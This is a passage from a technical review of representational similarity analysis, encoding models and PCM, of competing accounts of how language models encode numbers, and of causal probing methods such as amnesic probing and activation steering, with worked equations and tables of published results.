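RSA loses the average pattern, because distances don't change when the same pattern is added to every row of U. Distances therefore determine G only after the researcher subtracts the average pattern. Noise also inflates ordinary distances, because it enters them squared. Brain-imaging researchers usually correct for this by measuring the difference between two patterns in each of two separate runs and multiplying the results, so that the noise cancels on average.

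Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte compared the three methods on simulated brain data. In one simulation, the rival hypotheses were that the geometry of finger movement representations follows muscle activity or the statistics of everyday movement. In another, the hypotheses were the seven layers of an image-recognition network. PCM identified the model that generated the data most often, as theory predicts when the data meet PCM's assumptions exactly. But it beat the best version of RSA by only 1.5 to 3.0 percentage points, and encoding analysis with a penalty by 0.9 to 2.0 points. So for most purposes, the choice among well-executed versions of the three methods matters less than the choice of hypotheses.

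### Why the penalty belongs to the hypothesis

Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte show that regularisation, a penalty on large weights, changes which hypothesis the researcher is testing.

One hypothesis about the four Othello positions has the features m and t. Another has m and 0.1t, which means that the turn has only a weak effect on the activations. Ordinary least squares fits both equally well, because a weight ten times as large makes up for the smaller feature. It tests only which profiles are possible combinations of the features.

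Ridge regression, which penalises the sum of squared weights, does distinguish them. When the features are uncorrelated, as they are here, it multiplies each feature's least-squares contribution to the prediction by

q / (q + λ)

where q is the feature's sum of squares over the inputs and λ is the strength of the penalty. With λ = 1, the factor for m or t is 4/5, or 0.8, while the factor for 0.1t is 0.04/1.04, or about 0.04. The second hypothesis therefore predicts almost no effect of the turn, and it will do badly on held-out data if the effect is large.

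In Bayesian terms, the ridge penalty is a zero-mean Gaussian prior on the weights. This prior and the features together determine G. A penalty of a different form would imply a different distribution of profiles. The best λ is the ratio of the noise variance to the signal strength. Shen and colleagues' encoding probe for speech networks also penalised large weights, so its results depend partly on how they scaled their features.

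Leaving out the penalty can make a comparison useless. In Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte's simulations, encoding analysis without a penalty worked best when they reduced each model to two, three or five features, depending on the experiment. Adding more features made the models harder to tell apart. Once the models had as many features as the inputs could distinguish, each could fit any profile, and model selection fell to chance. With a penalty, accuracy rose as they added features.

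### The feature fallacy

A model's success supports the distribution of profiles that it predicts, but many other sets of features predict the same distribution. So if the hypothesis with ownership and turn beats its rivals, we cannot infer that the network has one feature for ownership and another for the turn. Kriegeskorte and Douglas call this inference the "feature fallacy", a term they take from Diedrichsen.

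The proof takes one line. Let R be an orthogonal matrix, which means that RRᵀ = I and that R only rotates or reflects. Replace the features M with the mixtures MR, and keep a penalty that treats all weights alike, so that Ω = I. Then

(MR)(MR)ᵀ = MRRᵀMᵀ = MMᵀ

Both feature sets predict the same G, so encoding analysis with that penalty, PCM, and RSA with Euclidean distances will each give the two sets the same score on any data.

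The rotated features can have a natural interpretation of their own. Rotating and reflecting m and t can produce

(m + t)/√2 = (√2, 0, 0, −√2)

(m − t)/√2 = (0, √2, −√2, 0)

The disc is black in positions A and D and white in B and C. One of the new features gives the owner of a black disc and is zero for white discs, and the other gives the owner of a white disc and is zero for black discs. So the hypothesis that the network records who owns the disc and whose turn it is has the same geometry as the hypothesis that it records the ownership of black discs and white discs separately. Making one of the original features stronger doesn't remove the ambiguity, because a researcher can rotate the rescaled features too.

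The table gives the entry of G that the ownership-alone and colour-alone hypotheses each predict for each pair of positions.

| Pair | Ownership | Colour | Ownership and turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| A, C | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| A, D | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| B, C | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| B, D | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| C, D | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The ownership and colour columns differ in four of the six pairs. If ownership is right, A and B should produce identical patterns, but if colour is right, their patterns should be as far apart as those of any two positions. Given enough data, any of the three methods could be used to tell which hypothesis is right.

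Two sets with the same number of features predict the same G exactly when one set is a rotation or reflection of the other. If the sets differ in size, the same rule applies after padding the smaller one with columns of zeros. Rotating or reflecting a single feature can only flip its sign, so geometry can distinguish any two single-feature hypotheses unless they differ only in sign. With several features, geometry can show the space they span and how strongly the activations vary in each direction within it, but not which axes in that space are the real features.

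Individual units can sometimes provide the missing evidence. If every unit responded to ownership or to the turn but never both, the units' profiles would lie along two lines, and those lines would identify the features. G loses this structure because it averages over units. Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte mention a method by Norman-Haignere and colleagues that looks for it by replacing the Gaussian distribution of weights with a Gamma distribution. The method helps only if the features produce such structure in the distribution of weights.

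### The dispute over inverted encoding models

The same ambiguity caused an argument in brain imaging. An inverted encoding model describes a stimulus by the responses of hypothetical channels, each tuned to one value of a feature such as orientation. The researcher fits weights that predict voxel responses from channel responses, then inverts the fitted model on new data to estimate how strongly each channel responded. The result tends to look like a neuron's tuning curve, with a peak at the orientation the person saw. Many studies have treated it as a picture of how the brain region represents the stimulus.

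Gardner and Liu (2019), in *Inverted Encoding Models Reconstruct an Arbitrary Model Response, Not the Stimulus*, showed that the shape of this curve depends on the channels that the researcher chose. Let R₁ be the table of channel responses and W₁ the fitted weights, so that the predicted voxel responses are R₁W₁. Now choose different channels with responses R₂ = R₁P, where P is any invertible matrix. Least squares gives

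W₂ = P⁻¹W₁

and so R₂W₂ = R₁PP⁻¹W₁ = R₁W₁. The two models predict the same voxel responses, even to stimuli that were not in the training data, so no measure of fit can favour one of them. But the reconstructed channel responses differ:

R̂₂ = R̂₁P

Because these models have no penalty on the weights, R can be chosen more freely than in the feature fallacy, where it had to be a rotation or reflection.

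To see how misleading the curves could be, Gardner and Liu simulated 100 voxels containing neurons with single-peaked tuning and analysed them using channels with two peaks about 67 degrees apart. The reconstruction also had two peaks when there was little noise, but seemed to have one when there was more. Someone who treated the curves as a direct picture of the representation would have concluded that it had changed shape, although the simulated neurons' tuning was the same. Gardner and Liu recommend calculating the probability of each orientation given the voxel responses. In their simulations this produced a single peak at the true orientation, even with the two-peaked channels.

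Sprague, Boynton and Serences (2019), in *The Importance of Considering Model Choices When Interpreting Results in Computational Neuroimaging*, object to the word "arbitrary". They argue that the reconstruction is unique once a researcher has stated which channels the model uses. Other methods also depend on a choice of coordinates. A neuron's receptive field, for instance, could be described equally well by Fourier components or by positions on a screen. They also point out that many studies use the method to compare experimental conditions under one fixed model. In their simulation, neurons responded 1.8 times as strongly in one condition as in the other, and the reconstruction was larger in that condition whether the channels had one peak or two.

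The algebra supports them on this point. Multiplying R̂₁ by 1.8 also multiplies R̂₁P by 1.8, so a change in overall strength appears whichever channels are chosen. But because P mixes the channels, a curve that narrows with one set may not narrow with another. Sprague and colleagues concede that changes in width are hard to interpret, that a clear peak does not validate the channels, and that the units are arbitrary.

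The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, because both accept comparisons between models that are not related by an invertible matrix. Gardner and Liu give the example of a study of the visual area hV4 in which six channels tuned to different hues matched the data better than four channels based on opposing signals from the eye's cones.

### Testing the methods on known answers

Nobody knows the right model of a brain region, so a researcher cannot tell from brain data alone whether a comparison has picked it. One solution is to generate data from a known model, include that model among the candidates, and check whether the comparison picks it.

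Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Inference on Representational Geometries*, simulated voxels that averaged neighbouring units in one layer of AlexNet, an image-recognition network. They added noise and used RSA to infer which layer the data came from. At the 5% significance level, a wrong layer beat the right one in about 1.5% of cases. When the analyst did not know how the voxels averaged the units, some analyses that ignored the averaging systematically selected the wrong layer. Models that fitted the averaging to the data did much better, though not quite as well as a model with the correct averaging built in.

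Their simulations also show the danger of generalising from too few inputs. They created pairs of models that performed equally well over 1,000 inputs, then tested each pair on a smaller sample. When the statistical tests accounted for differences between subjects but not for the choice of inputs, one model was wrongly judged better in up to 60% of cases, and adding subjects made the problem worse.

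The obvious solution is to resample both the subjects and the inputs and see how much the scores vary. This turns out to count the measurement noise three times, so Schütt and colleagues combine three estimates of the variance:

σ² = 2(σ²_subjects + σ²_inputs) − σ²_both

Each estimate on the right comes from resampling the subjects, the inputs or both. For artificial networks, copies trained from different random starting weights could replace the subjects.

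Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *No Universal Winner in Model Selection*, compared how accurately regression and RSA could be used to tell a true model from a rival. In each simulation, the true model had 20 features, and the rival had new values in place of some of them. When the response was a weighted sum of the features, regression was correct 94.2% of the time, compared with 91.6% for RSA with a Pearson correlation and 85.3% for RSA with a rank correlation. When the response was generated by passing the distances between inputs through an S-shaped function, RSA was correct 99.0% of the time and regression 95.9%. But RSA's advantage depended on using correlation distance, which ignores the overall level and size of a pattern. With Euclidean distance, its accuracy was only 83.4%.

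They also simulated responses in 121 voxels and included PCM. With 200 inputs and strong noise, the methods chose the true model in the following percentages of simulations.

| Noise | Regression | PCM | RSA, correlation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent between voxels | 92.3 | 94.7 | 91.4 |
| Correlated between nearby voxels | 86.5 | 98.4 | 88.2 |

PCM has a large lead in the second row partly because Gao and colleagues gave it an estimate of how the noise was correlated, which the other two methods in the table did not use.

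One of their control analyses illustrates the algebra of the feature fallacy. Rotating the features did not change the accuracy of regression or Euclidean RSA, because a rotation preserves G. Rescaling the rotated features to equal variance also had no effect on regression, because the regression had no penalty and so depended only on the space the features spanned. But the rescaling sharply reduced the accuracy of Euclidean RSA, in one case almost to chance. A routine preprocessing step can therefore change the hypothesis being tested.

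Researchers often rank artificial networks by how well they predict brain recordings, and sometimes infer from the ranking that the brain has, say, recurrent connections. In *System Identification of Neural Systems*, Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) asked whether such comparisons can reveal a network's architecture. The scores differed little, with a standard deviation of less than 0.03 across the networks they tested against three areas of the monkey visual cortex.

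They replaced the brain with a network of known architecture and tried to identify it from six candidates, including one with the same architecture and training data but different starting weights. Regression gave the highest score to the right architecture for most layers, but not for several layers of three of the networks. In one case, regression matched ResNet18, which has no recurrent connections, to the recurrent network CORnet-S. The same mismatch in brain data would have led an experimenter to a false conclusion about recurrence.

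Han and colleagues also used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which for activations X and Y, centred so that each unit averages zero, is

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Rearranging the products shows that this is the cosine similarity between the second-moment matrices of X and Y, with each matrix treated as one long list of numbers. CKA gave the highest score to the right architecture for every target they tested, although some wrong ones came close.

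The broader question of whether a target was a convolutional network or a transformer was harder to answer. When Han and colleagues compared 12 convolutional networks with 14 transformers, leaving out the target's exact architecture, the two groups' scores overlapped heavily. Their CKA scores did not differ significantly for seven layers of one convolutional target and seven layers of a transformer target. The conditions were favourable, with no noise and far more units than experimenters can record. A small lead on a ranking of brain models is therefore weak evidence about the brain's architecture.

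### How much freedom to allow, and how high a score can go

A researcher comparing a model with a set of activations has to decide how far the model may adapt to them. Kriegeskorte and Douglas describe two extremes. A fixed comparison takes the model's geometry as it stands, as RSA usually does. A fully flexible one lets every measured unit be any weighted sum of the model's features. In between, the researcher can fit one strength for each feature or group of features:

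G = ω₁C₁ + ω₂C₂ + …

where each C is the matrix that one feature or group predicts and each ω is a strength that cannot be negative. For the Othello positions this could be G = ω₁mmᵀ + ω₂ttᵀ. A fixed hypothesis with equal strengths would lose points if the network represented ownership more strongly than the turn, even if it had identified the right features.

Flexibility also helps wrong models. In one of Gao and colleagues' simulations, fitting weights from features to voxels raised the true model's match with held-out data from 0.367 to 0.616, but it raised the rival's from 0.333 to 0.585, so the gap between them shrank slightly. In a noisier simulation with correlated noise, fitting the weights reduced correct choices from 72.8% to 67.6%. A better fit therefore doesn't guarantee a better decision between hypotheses. Brain imaging needs some flexibility because voxels average the activity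 of neurons. Researchers who read a network's activations directly have no such averaging to correct for, so they can more easily justify a restricted comparison.

Scores also need to be compared with the noise ceiling, the highest score that any model could achieve given the noise in the data. If a model explains 20% of the variance and the ceiling is 25%, it has explained four-fifths of the explainable variance. If even the best model scores well below the ceiling, that suggests the right hypothesis isn't among those tested. For activations that a researcher can read exactly, the ceiling is 100%.

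Even the right architecture may not reach the noise ceiling. Han and colleagues found that AlexNet predicted brain recordings about as well as it predicted another AlexNet with different starting weights, although the recordings were noisy and the second network was not. It would be useful to report the score for a copy of the network with different starting weights alongside the noise ceiling.

### Inputs on which the hypotheses disagree

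More data will not distinguish two hypotheses that make the same predictions for all of it. In the table of Othello positions, ownership and colour agree on exactly two pairs, A with C and B with D, and in each pair the same player is about to move. A million positions with black to move would therefore not show which hypothesis was right, whereas positions A and B alone would be enough without noise.

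The researcher can look for such inputs in advance by calculating the distances each hypothesis predicts for many candidate inputs and keeping those where the predictions differ most. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020) called inputs chosen for disagreement "controversial stimuli". Han and colleagues also recommend designing critical stimuli instead of relying on overall fit. They suggest distinguishing a network with dense connections from one with only local connections by testing whether widely separated parts of an image interact in their effect on the responses.

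Their own results show how much the inputs matter. The right architecture was easier to identify with photographs and realistic synthetic objects than with images of texture and noise. This was true even in early layers, although neuroscientists commonly use texture and noise to study early visual areas. The comparison isn't quite fair, since there were only 135 texture and noise images and at least 3,000 of every other kind. But images from the web worked at least as well as images from the networks' training collection, so the test images did not have to match the training set.

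Inputs chosen because the hypotheses disagree on them are often unusual, so the hypothesis that scores best on them might not best describe activations on ordinary inputs. A sensible design would use both kinds of input and report the scores separately. But no choice of inputs can distinguish the pair of features for ownership and turn from the pair for black and white discs, because the same rotation converts one pair into the other at every position.

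## Competing accounts of how language models represent numbers

Researchers have proposed at least four ways language models might represent whole numbers: as the value itself, as its logarithm, as a separate circle for each decimal digit, and as a helix that combines a line with several circles. Each has some experimental support, but they predict different activations and mistakes for a number such as 347. The studies used different models, ranges of numbers and layers, which explains part of the disagreement.

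### A single scale

Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, gave two LLaMA-2 models and Mistral-7B addition problems with numbers of two to ten digits. At each layer they fitted a linear probe to the activations h at a number's last digit. Despite the paper's title, the probe predicts the logarithm of the number x, not x itself:

log₂ x ≈ wᵀh + k

The target for 347 is about 8.44. The predictions correlated strongly with the targets at every layer, and probes with a hidden layer did no better. But fewer than half of the decoded numbers were within 1% of the correct value, a range of about 343.5 to 350.5 for 347.

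The number of digits alone could account for most of the high correlation. If the numbers of each length are spread evenly, digit count explains about 99% of the variance in the logarithm. At the first layer, the predictions clustered by length. Predictions in the middle layers were much closer to the true values, so those layers must contain information about more than length.

Zhu and colleagues also shifted Mistral-7B's activations in layers 14 to 19 along the direction of the probe's weights. This raised the model's answer to four-digit problems 73% of the time. They counted any increase as a success, and in one example the answer to 2936 + 3519 went from 6455 to 12515. The direction evidently affects the size of the answer, but it is far from determining the exact value.

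AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, studied how the numbers are spaced. They sampled numbers from groups around powers of ten (1 to 20, 81 to 120, 981 to 1020 and so on), projected the activations onto their first principal component, and fitted the gaps between the average positions pᵢ of successive groups:

pᵢ₊₁ − pᵢ ≈ αβⁱ

β is about 10 for even spacing and 1 for logarithmic spacing, because each power of ten is ten times the last. The six models had values from 0.54 to 1.33, much closer to logarithmic spacing. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, the component barely kept the numbers in order. When AlQuabeh and colleagues instead used a projection trained to predict x, β ranged from 1.15 to 14.87. Both results can be right, since activations with thousands of dimensions may contain one direction with logarithmic spacing and another with more even spacing.

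Length is a problem here too, because each group has roughly one more digit than the last, so a code for the number of digits would also give a β of 1. As a control, AlQuabeh and colleagues used random letter strings of matching lengths. In Pythia-2.8B and Mistral-7B, these strings also formed a well-ordered line, although it explained only about half as much variance as the line for numbers. AlQuabeh and colleagues did not test whether the models use the scale.

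Zhu and colleagues found that a linear probe could recover the logarithm of a number, so the linear and logarithmic accounts are closer than the papers' titles suggest. Cacioli (2026) tries to reconcile the two accounts in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, but mistakenly describes the probe's target as linear rather than logarithmic.

Cacioli's own comparison supports logarithmic spacing. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, distances between the activations for 26 numbers from 1 to 1000 had a rank correlation of 0.93 to 0.96 with differences in the logarithm, but only 0.51 to 0.69 with differences in value. Length explained much less of the variation than the logarithm did. However, 15 is the only one of the 17 numbers from 10 upwards that doesn't end in zero, so this set could hardly reveal a code for the units digit. Cacioli planned to test for periodic patterns only if the simpler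 models fitted badly, so never ran that test.

### A circle for each digit

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, trained probes to place each digit t on a circle:

circle(t) = (cos(2πt/10), sin(2πt/10))

Neighbouring digits are 36 degrees apart, so 347 has angles of 108, 144 and 252 degrees for its hundreds, tens and units. On held-out numbers up to 2000, the probes got every digit right 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B, averaged over all but the earliest layers. A probe that placed the whole number on one circle with 2000 positions was right less than 1% of the time.

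This comparison is uneven because the positions on the large circle are only 0.18 degrees apart, so the probe for the whole number had to be 200 times as precise as the probes for decimal digits. Its failure rules out an exact code of that kind but not an approximate one. The results for other bases are better evidence, because digits in base 9 or base 11 need about the same precision as decimal digits. Accuracy in other bases was typically no higher than 20%, except in base 5, where the probe did fairly well.

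Levy and Geva then edited Llama 3 8B's activations at layer 3 while it answered prompts such as "347 + 0 =". Moving the tens digit to the opposite side of its circle should change 347 to 397. The model gave exactly the intended number 10% to 15% of the time, depending on the digit, and came close about half the time. Editing along a linear value direction produced the intended number less than 1% of the time.

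One of Zhu and colleagues' experiments also fits a digit code. While Mistral-7B was adding 5678 and 1234, they replaced the activations at the token "7" with those from the same position in 9999. The answer rose by 20, as if only that digit had changed.

### A line with several circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They modelled the activations for a number a as

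h(a) = C B(a)ᵀ

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

C is a fitted matrix, and the nine functions in B describe a generalised helix. The period-10 circle tracks the units digit, and the period-100 circle completes one turn every hundred numbers.

To test the helix, they ran GPT-J on a problem with the wrong first number, replaced the activations at that number's token with fitted activations for the right one, and measured how much the right answer's score rose. The best layer for each kind of replacement gave these increases.

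| Replacement | Increase in score |
|---|---|
| Actual activations | 8.34 |
| Helix | 7.21 |
| Circles without the line | 6.83 |
| First nine principal components | 6.13 |
| Polynomial of degree nine | 3.09 |

The helix did better than the principal components on addition, but worse on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0. The model's representation of numbers therefore has some structure that the helix does not capture.

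The line's small contribution is hard to interpret because a and the period-100 sine have a correlation of −0.78 over this range and can partly replace each other. Still, a line alone would be a poor basis for exact addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's number representations with an R² of 0.997, but adding positions along it gave the right answer less than 20% of the time for sums below 100, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J itself.

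Extending the formula to 347 goes beyond their evidence, since GPT-J's first principal component has a sharp break at 100. Only the linear term would encode the hundreds digit, because 47, 147, 247 and 347 have the same angles for all four periods. *Arithmetic in the Wild* reports an error in Llama-3.1-8B that fits this ambiguity. Moving the model's intermediate sum for "six months after August" into an ordinary addition prompt raised the probability of 14, as expected, but also that of 114. The paper reports that sums are encoded with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and traces this encoding to 28 neurons in one layer. Setting those neurons to zero cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%.

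Periodic patterns alone would be weaker evidence. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of every language model they examined, and also in how often each number occurs in text. An LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, had a stronger period-10 signal than a transformer trained on the same text, but a linear probe could not read the last digit from the LSTM's embeddings. On the transformer's embeddings, the probe scored 85, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

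They explain the difference with a simple code. Write a number as n = 10m + r, where r is its last digit, and let a single activation be

e(n) = Ar + Bm

For 347 this is 7A + 34B. The average activation depends on the last digit however large B is, which produces the peak. But a large enough B spreads out the numbers that share a last digit so much that the ten groups overlap. Kantamneni and Tegmark's replacement experiments avoid this objection because they tested what the model does with the fitted circles.

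### What the mistakes reveal

The table shows what each code contains for 347 and which wrong numbers a small disturbance would tend to produce.

| Code | Content for 347 | Likely mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 347 | 346, 348 |
| Logarithm | 8.44 | 343, 351, with larger misses for larger numbers |
| Digit circles | 108°, 144°, 252° | 346, 348, 337, 357, 247, 447 |
| Helix | 347 on the line; 180°, 144°, 252° and 169° for periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 | 337 or 357 if the period-100 angle slips; 247 or 447 if the line is imprecise |

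Levy and Geva found that when Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100. This counts against the hypothesis that the model represents numbers only by their overall value. They also found that for sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the errors changed a single digit, often not the units digit. This is weaker evidence against the hypothesis, because an error of 1 or 10 also changes only one digit nine times out of ten.

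Their comparison task gives similar evidence. The model had to pick the larger of two numbers that differed in one digit. It was right 94% of the time when the units differed, 97% when the tens differed and 92% when the hundreds differed. If it compared values on a noisy scale, it should have done best on the hundreds, where the two numbers were furthest apart.

GPT-J's mistakes fit both the digit circles and the helix. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were too low by exactly 10 and 27.9% were too high by exactly 10. Errors on numbers near a multiple of 100 could help distinguish the two codes. For example, if the representation of 397 slips up by one step in the tens, separate digit circles would turn the 9 into a 0 without carrying, giving 307. On the helix, the period-100 angle would move from 97 to 7 while the linear component stayed near 397, so the nearest match would be 407. Only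 about a tenth of errors would fall at such a boundary, so this difference is hard to see in overall counts of single-digit errors.

A model can also represent the inputs correctly and make a mistake later. Kantamneni and Tegmark checked whether GPT-J's errors came from failing to carry. If they did, answers that were 10 too low should have been more common when the units digits added up to at least 10, but they weren't. They suspect the errors come from the step that turns the helix into an answer, because the model's scores for possible answers rise and fall with a period of 10.

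In another model, carrying does seem to be the problem. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, had Qwen3-4B add three ten-digit numbers, which it does one digit at a time. They propose that the model combines the sum r of the digits in a column with a continuous estimate of the carry:

digit = (r + ⌊Φ + ε⌋) mod 10

Here Φ is the total of the columns to the right, measured in units of the current column, ε is noise, and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. For example, in 124 + 108 + 115 = 347, the tens column adds up to 3 and the units to 17, so Φ is 1.7, the carry is 1, and the tens digit is 4. If ε exceeds 0.3, the carry becomes 2 and the answer 357, so noise in a continuous quantity causes what looks like a slip in a digit code. Errors should therefore be most common when Φ is near a whole number, and Wen and colleagues observed this pattern.

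### Which accounts can hold together

Numbers cannot be spaced both evenly and logarithmically along a single direction over a wide range. Most of the other accounts are compatible. A network could use a rough magnitude for comparisons and estimates and precise circles for exact arithmetic, and the helix account already combines the two.

The digit circles and the helix share the period-10 circle for the units but differ on the tens. A tens-digit circle has the same angle for every number from 340 to 349 and then jumps by 36 degrees at 350, whereas the helix's period-100 circle turns by 3.6 degrees at each step. The two accounts imply different distances between activations, so this isn't a case of the feature fallacy, in which different features predict the same geometry. The table assumes digit circles of radius 1 in perpendicular planes, and perpendicular sine and cosine directions of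 equal length for each period of the helix.

| Step | Value | log₂ | Digit circles, squared distance | Helix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 348 to 349 | 1 | 0.0041 | 0.38 | d |
| 349 to 350 | 1 | 0.0041 | 0.76 | d |
| 399 to 400 | 1 | 0.0036 | 1.15 | d |

On the helix, the distance d between two numbers depends only on their difference. With digit circles, d grows with the number of digits that differ. A network could also fall between the two, because adding circles with periods such as 50 and 20 to the period-100 circle can make the smooth turn of that circle more like a series of steps.

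Different networks may also encode numbers differently. Llama 3 models have a single token for every number up to 999, while *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) notes that Gemma and Qwen split even two-digit numbers. When 347 is split into three tokens, the network has to assemble its value over several layers, and a probe at the last digit may find that value only partly computed. Levy and Geva found digit circles with both kinds of tokenisation, so tokenisation doesn't fully explain which code a network uses.

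The layer also matters. Cacioli moved Llama's activations along a magnitude direction while the model compared quantities. At layer 5, this changed the answers 4.1 times as much as moving the activations in random directions. At layer 23, where the logarithmic pattern was strongest, it changed them only 1.2 times as much. A study of late layers could therefore describe the spacing accurately but miss the representation the model uses for comparisons.

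### Comparisons on shared data

Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, come closest to a direct comparison. They applied four probes to the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999 in Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models. One probe predicted the number's value and another its logarithm. The other two assigned each of the 1,000 numbers a fixed code and picked the number whose code best matched the embedding. One used codes made of sines and cosines, and the other used binary digits. They tested each probe only on numbers absent from its training data.

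The sinusoidal probe did best and was nearly perfect in most models. OLMo 2 32B was an exception. Its embeddings show little sign of sinusoidal structure, yet it gets only 0.05% of additions wrong, so accurate arithmetic doesn't require that structure at the input. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) extends the sinusoidal result to later layers.

Part of the sinusoidal probe's advantage over the value and logarithm probes may come from its form. Those two each computed a single weighted sum that had to be within half a unit of the right number, while the sinusoidal probe could use 100 intermediate dimensions. The binary probe had the same form as the sinusoidal probe and still did worse, which is better evidence for periodic structure. However, Kadlčík and colleagues did not include decimal digit circles, and a mixture of sines and cosines can imitate both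 those circles and a helix. Their result therefore favours periodic codes over a single scale but does not distinguish between digits and a helix.

None of these studies compares all four accounts on the same activations. Llama 3 8B would be a good starting point because it represents each number up to 999 as one token, and Levy and Geva have already found digit circles in it. A researcher could record the activations for every number in the same prompts and fit an encoding probe for each account at several layers. Holding out blocks of numbers, such as 340 to 359, would test whether each code extends to decades it was not fitted to. The researcher could score the steps from 349 to 350 and from 399 to 400 separately, because an average over all pairs would mostly reflect steps within a decade. The researcher could then replace the model's activation for 347 with each account's reconstruction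 in copying, comparison and addition problems. Repeating the procedure on Mistral 7B would show how much the results depend on each number being a single token.

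## Testing whether the network uses what a probe can read

If a network uses a piece of information, changing that information inside the network should change the output in a predictable way. A probe's weights pick out a direction in the activations, which suggests where to make the change. Researchers can remove that direction and see what the network can no longer do, or push the activations along it and see whether the output changes as predicted. Both experiments can mislead, because an edit may change more or less than the researcher intended, and the rest of the network may compensate for it.

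### Removing what the probe reads

Let w be the weights of a linear probe and h the activations. Subtracting the part of h that lies along w gives

h′ = h − (wᵀh / ‖w‖²) w

The probe's weighted sum, wᵀh′, is now zero for every input, and the network continues its computation from h′. To remove several directions at once, the researcher makes perpendicular directions of length 1 the columns of a matrix U and computes

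h′ = h − αUUᵀh

where α = 1 removes them completely and a smaller α only weakens them.

Removing a single direction is often not enough. In the earlier example, a₁ = z + n and a₂ = n, where the target z has variance 1 and the unrelated n has variance 10. The probe's weights are (1, −1), and removing that direction leaves both activations equal to n + z/2, from which a new probe can still explain about 2% of the variance in z. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) therefore trains a new probe on what is left, removes its direction, and repeats until new probes do hardly better than always giving the most common answer.

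In this example, another round of INLP would set both activations to zero. That removes the last trace of z but also destroys n. If the network needed n, its output would suffer, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that it needed z. It would be better to subtract along v = (1, 0), the direction in which z moves the activations:

h′ = h − (wᵀh) v = (n, n)

This removes z and leaves n alone. LEACE, a newer erasure method, would give the same result here.

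### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to find out which grammatical properties BERT needs to predict words. They removed one property at a time from the final layer's activations and measured how often BERT still gave the right word. In this version of the test, the input included the word to be predicted, so BERT's accuracy before any removal was about 94%. All accuracies in the table are percentages.

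| Property | Probe accuracy (commonest label) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 (11.4) | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5 (13.2) | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3 (31.8) | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 (86.1) | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
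| Start of a phrase | 85.1 (59.3) | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 (58.5) | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The last column shows why a removal experiment needs a control that removes the same number of random directions. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, so removing any 738 of them leaves very little. The large drop for grammatical relations is therefore weak evidence that BERT uses them. The evidence for broad parts of speech is much stronger, because removing the probes' 264 directions lowered the score by 32 points, while removing 264 random directions lowered it by less than 5.

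As another control, Elazar and colleagues gave the removed labels back as extra inputs and retrained the output layer. Accuracy recovered fully for broad parts of speech but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, which suggests that removing grammatical relations had also destroyed unrelated information.

Probes could read phrase boundaries well, but removing that information did not harm the network's performance. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the damage from removal was close to zero, although six properties are too few to establish that the two are unrelated.

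BERT's mistakes are more informative than its overall drop in accuracy. Removing information about broad parts of speech cut its accuracy at guessing hidden determiners (words such as "the") from 82% to 17%, but its accuracy on nouns fell only from 43% to 34%. It often put a noun or verb where a grammatical word belonged, for instance "rotate" instead of "and". We would expect these mistakes if BERT uses part of speech to decide what kind of word fits.

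The phrase-boundary result applies only to the final layer. When words were hidden, removing the boundaries from some middle layers reduced accuracy, so BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers but no longer use them by the final one.

### Steering along a probe's direction

Steering adds a direction instead of removing one, as the linear edits to Othello-GPT did:

h′ = h + λŵ

Here ŵ is the probe's direction scaled to length 1, and λ is the strength of the edit. Steering tests a more specific prediction than removal, because the output should move in a chosen direction and not just get worse. The Othello-GPT edits changed the output as predicted.

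To support a claim of use, the effect should be larger than that of random directions of the same length added at the same place. The output should also stay coherent, and properties that the researcher did not mean to change should stay the same. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, score edits on completeness (whether the targeted property changes as intended) and selectivity (whether other properties are preserved). They combine the two scores C and S as

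reliability = 2CS / (C + S)

An edit with perfect completeness and a selectivity of 0.5 gets 0.67.

Khorasani and colleagues also warn that a probe may draw its boundary between two values in a different place than the model does. Their alternative edits the activations without a probe. To change "is" to "are", it repeatedly moves them in the direction that most increases the model's score for "are" minus its score for "is". These edits were more reliable than earlier methods on two sets of grammatical tests. But they are less useful for testing whether a model uses a given variable, because the method searches for whatever changes the output. At the last layer, the direction depends only on the output weights for the two words, so it would be the same even if the activations contained nothing about grammatical number.

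### Readable early in training, but not causal

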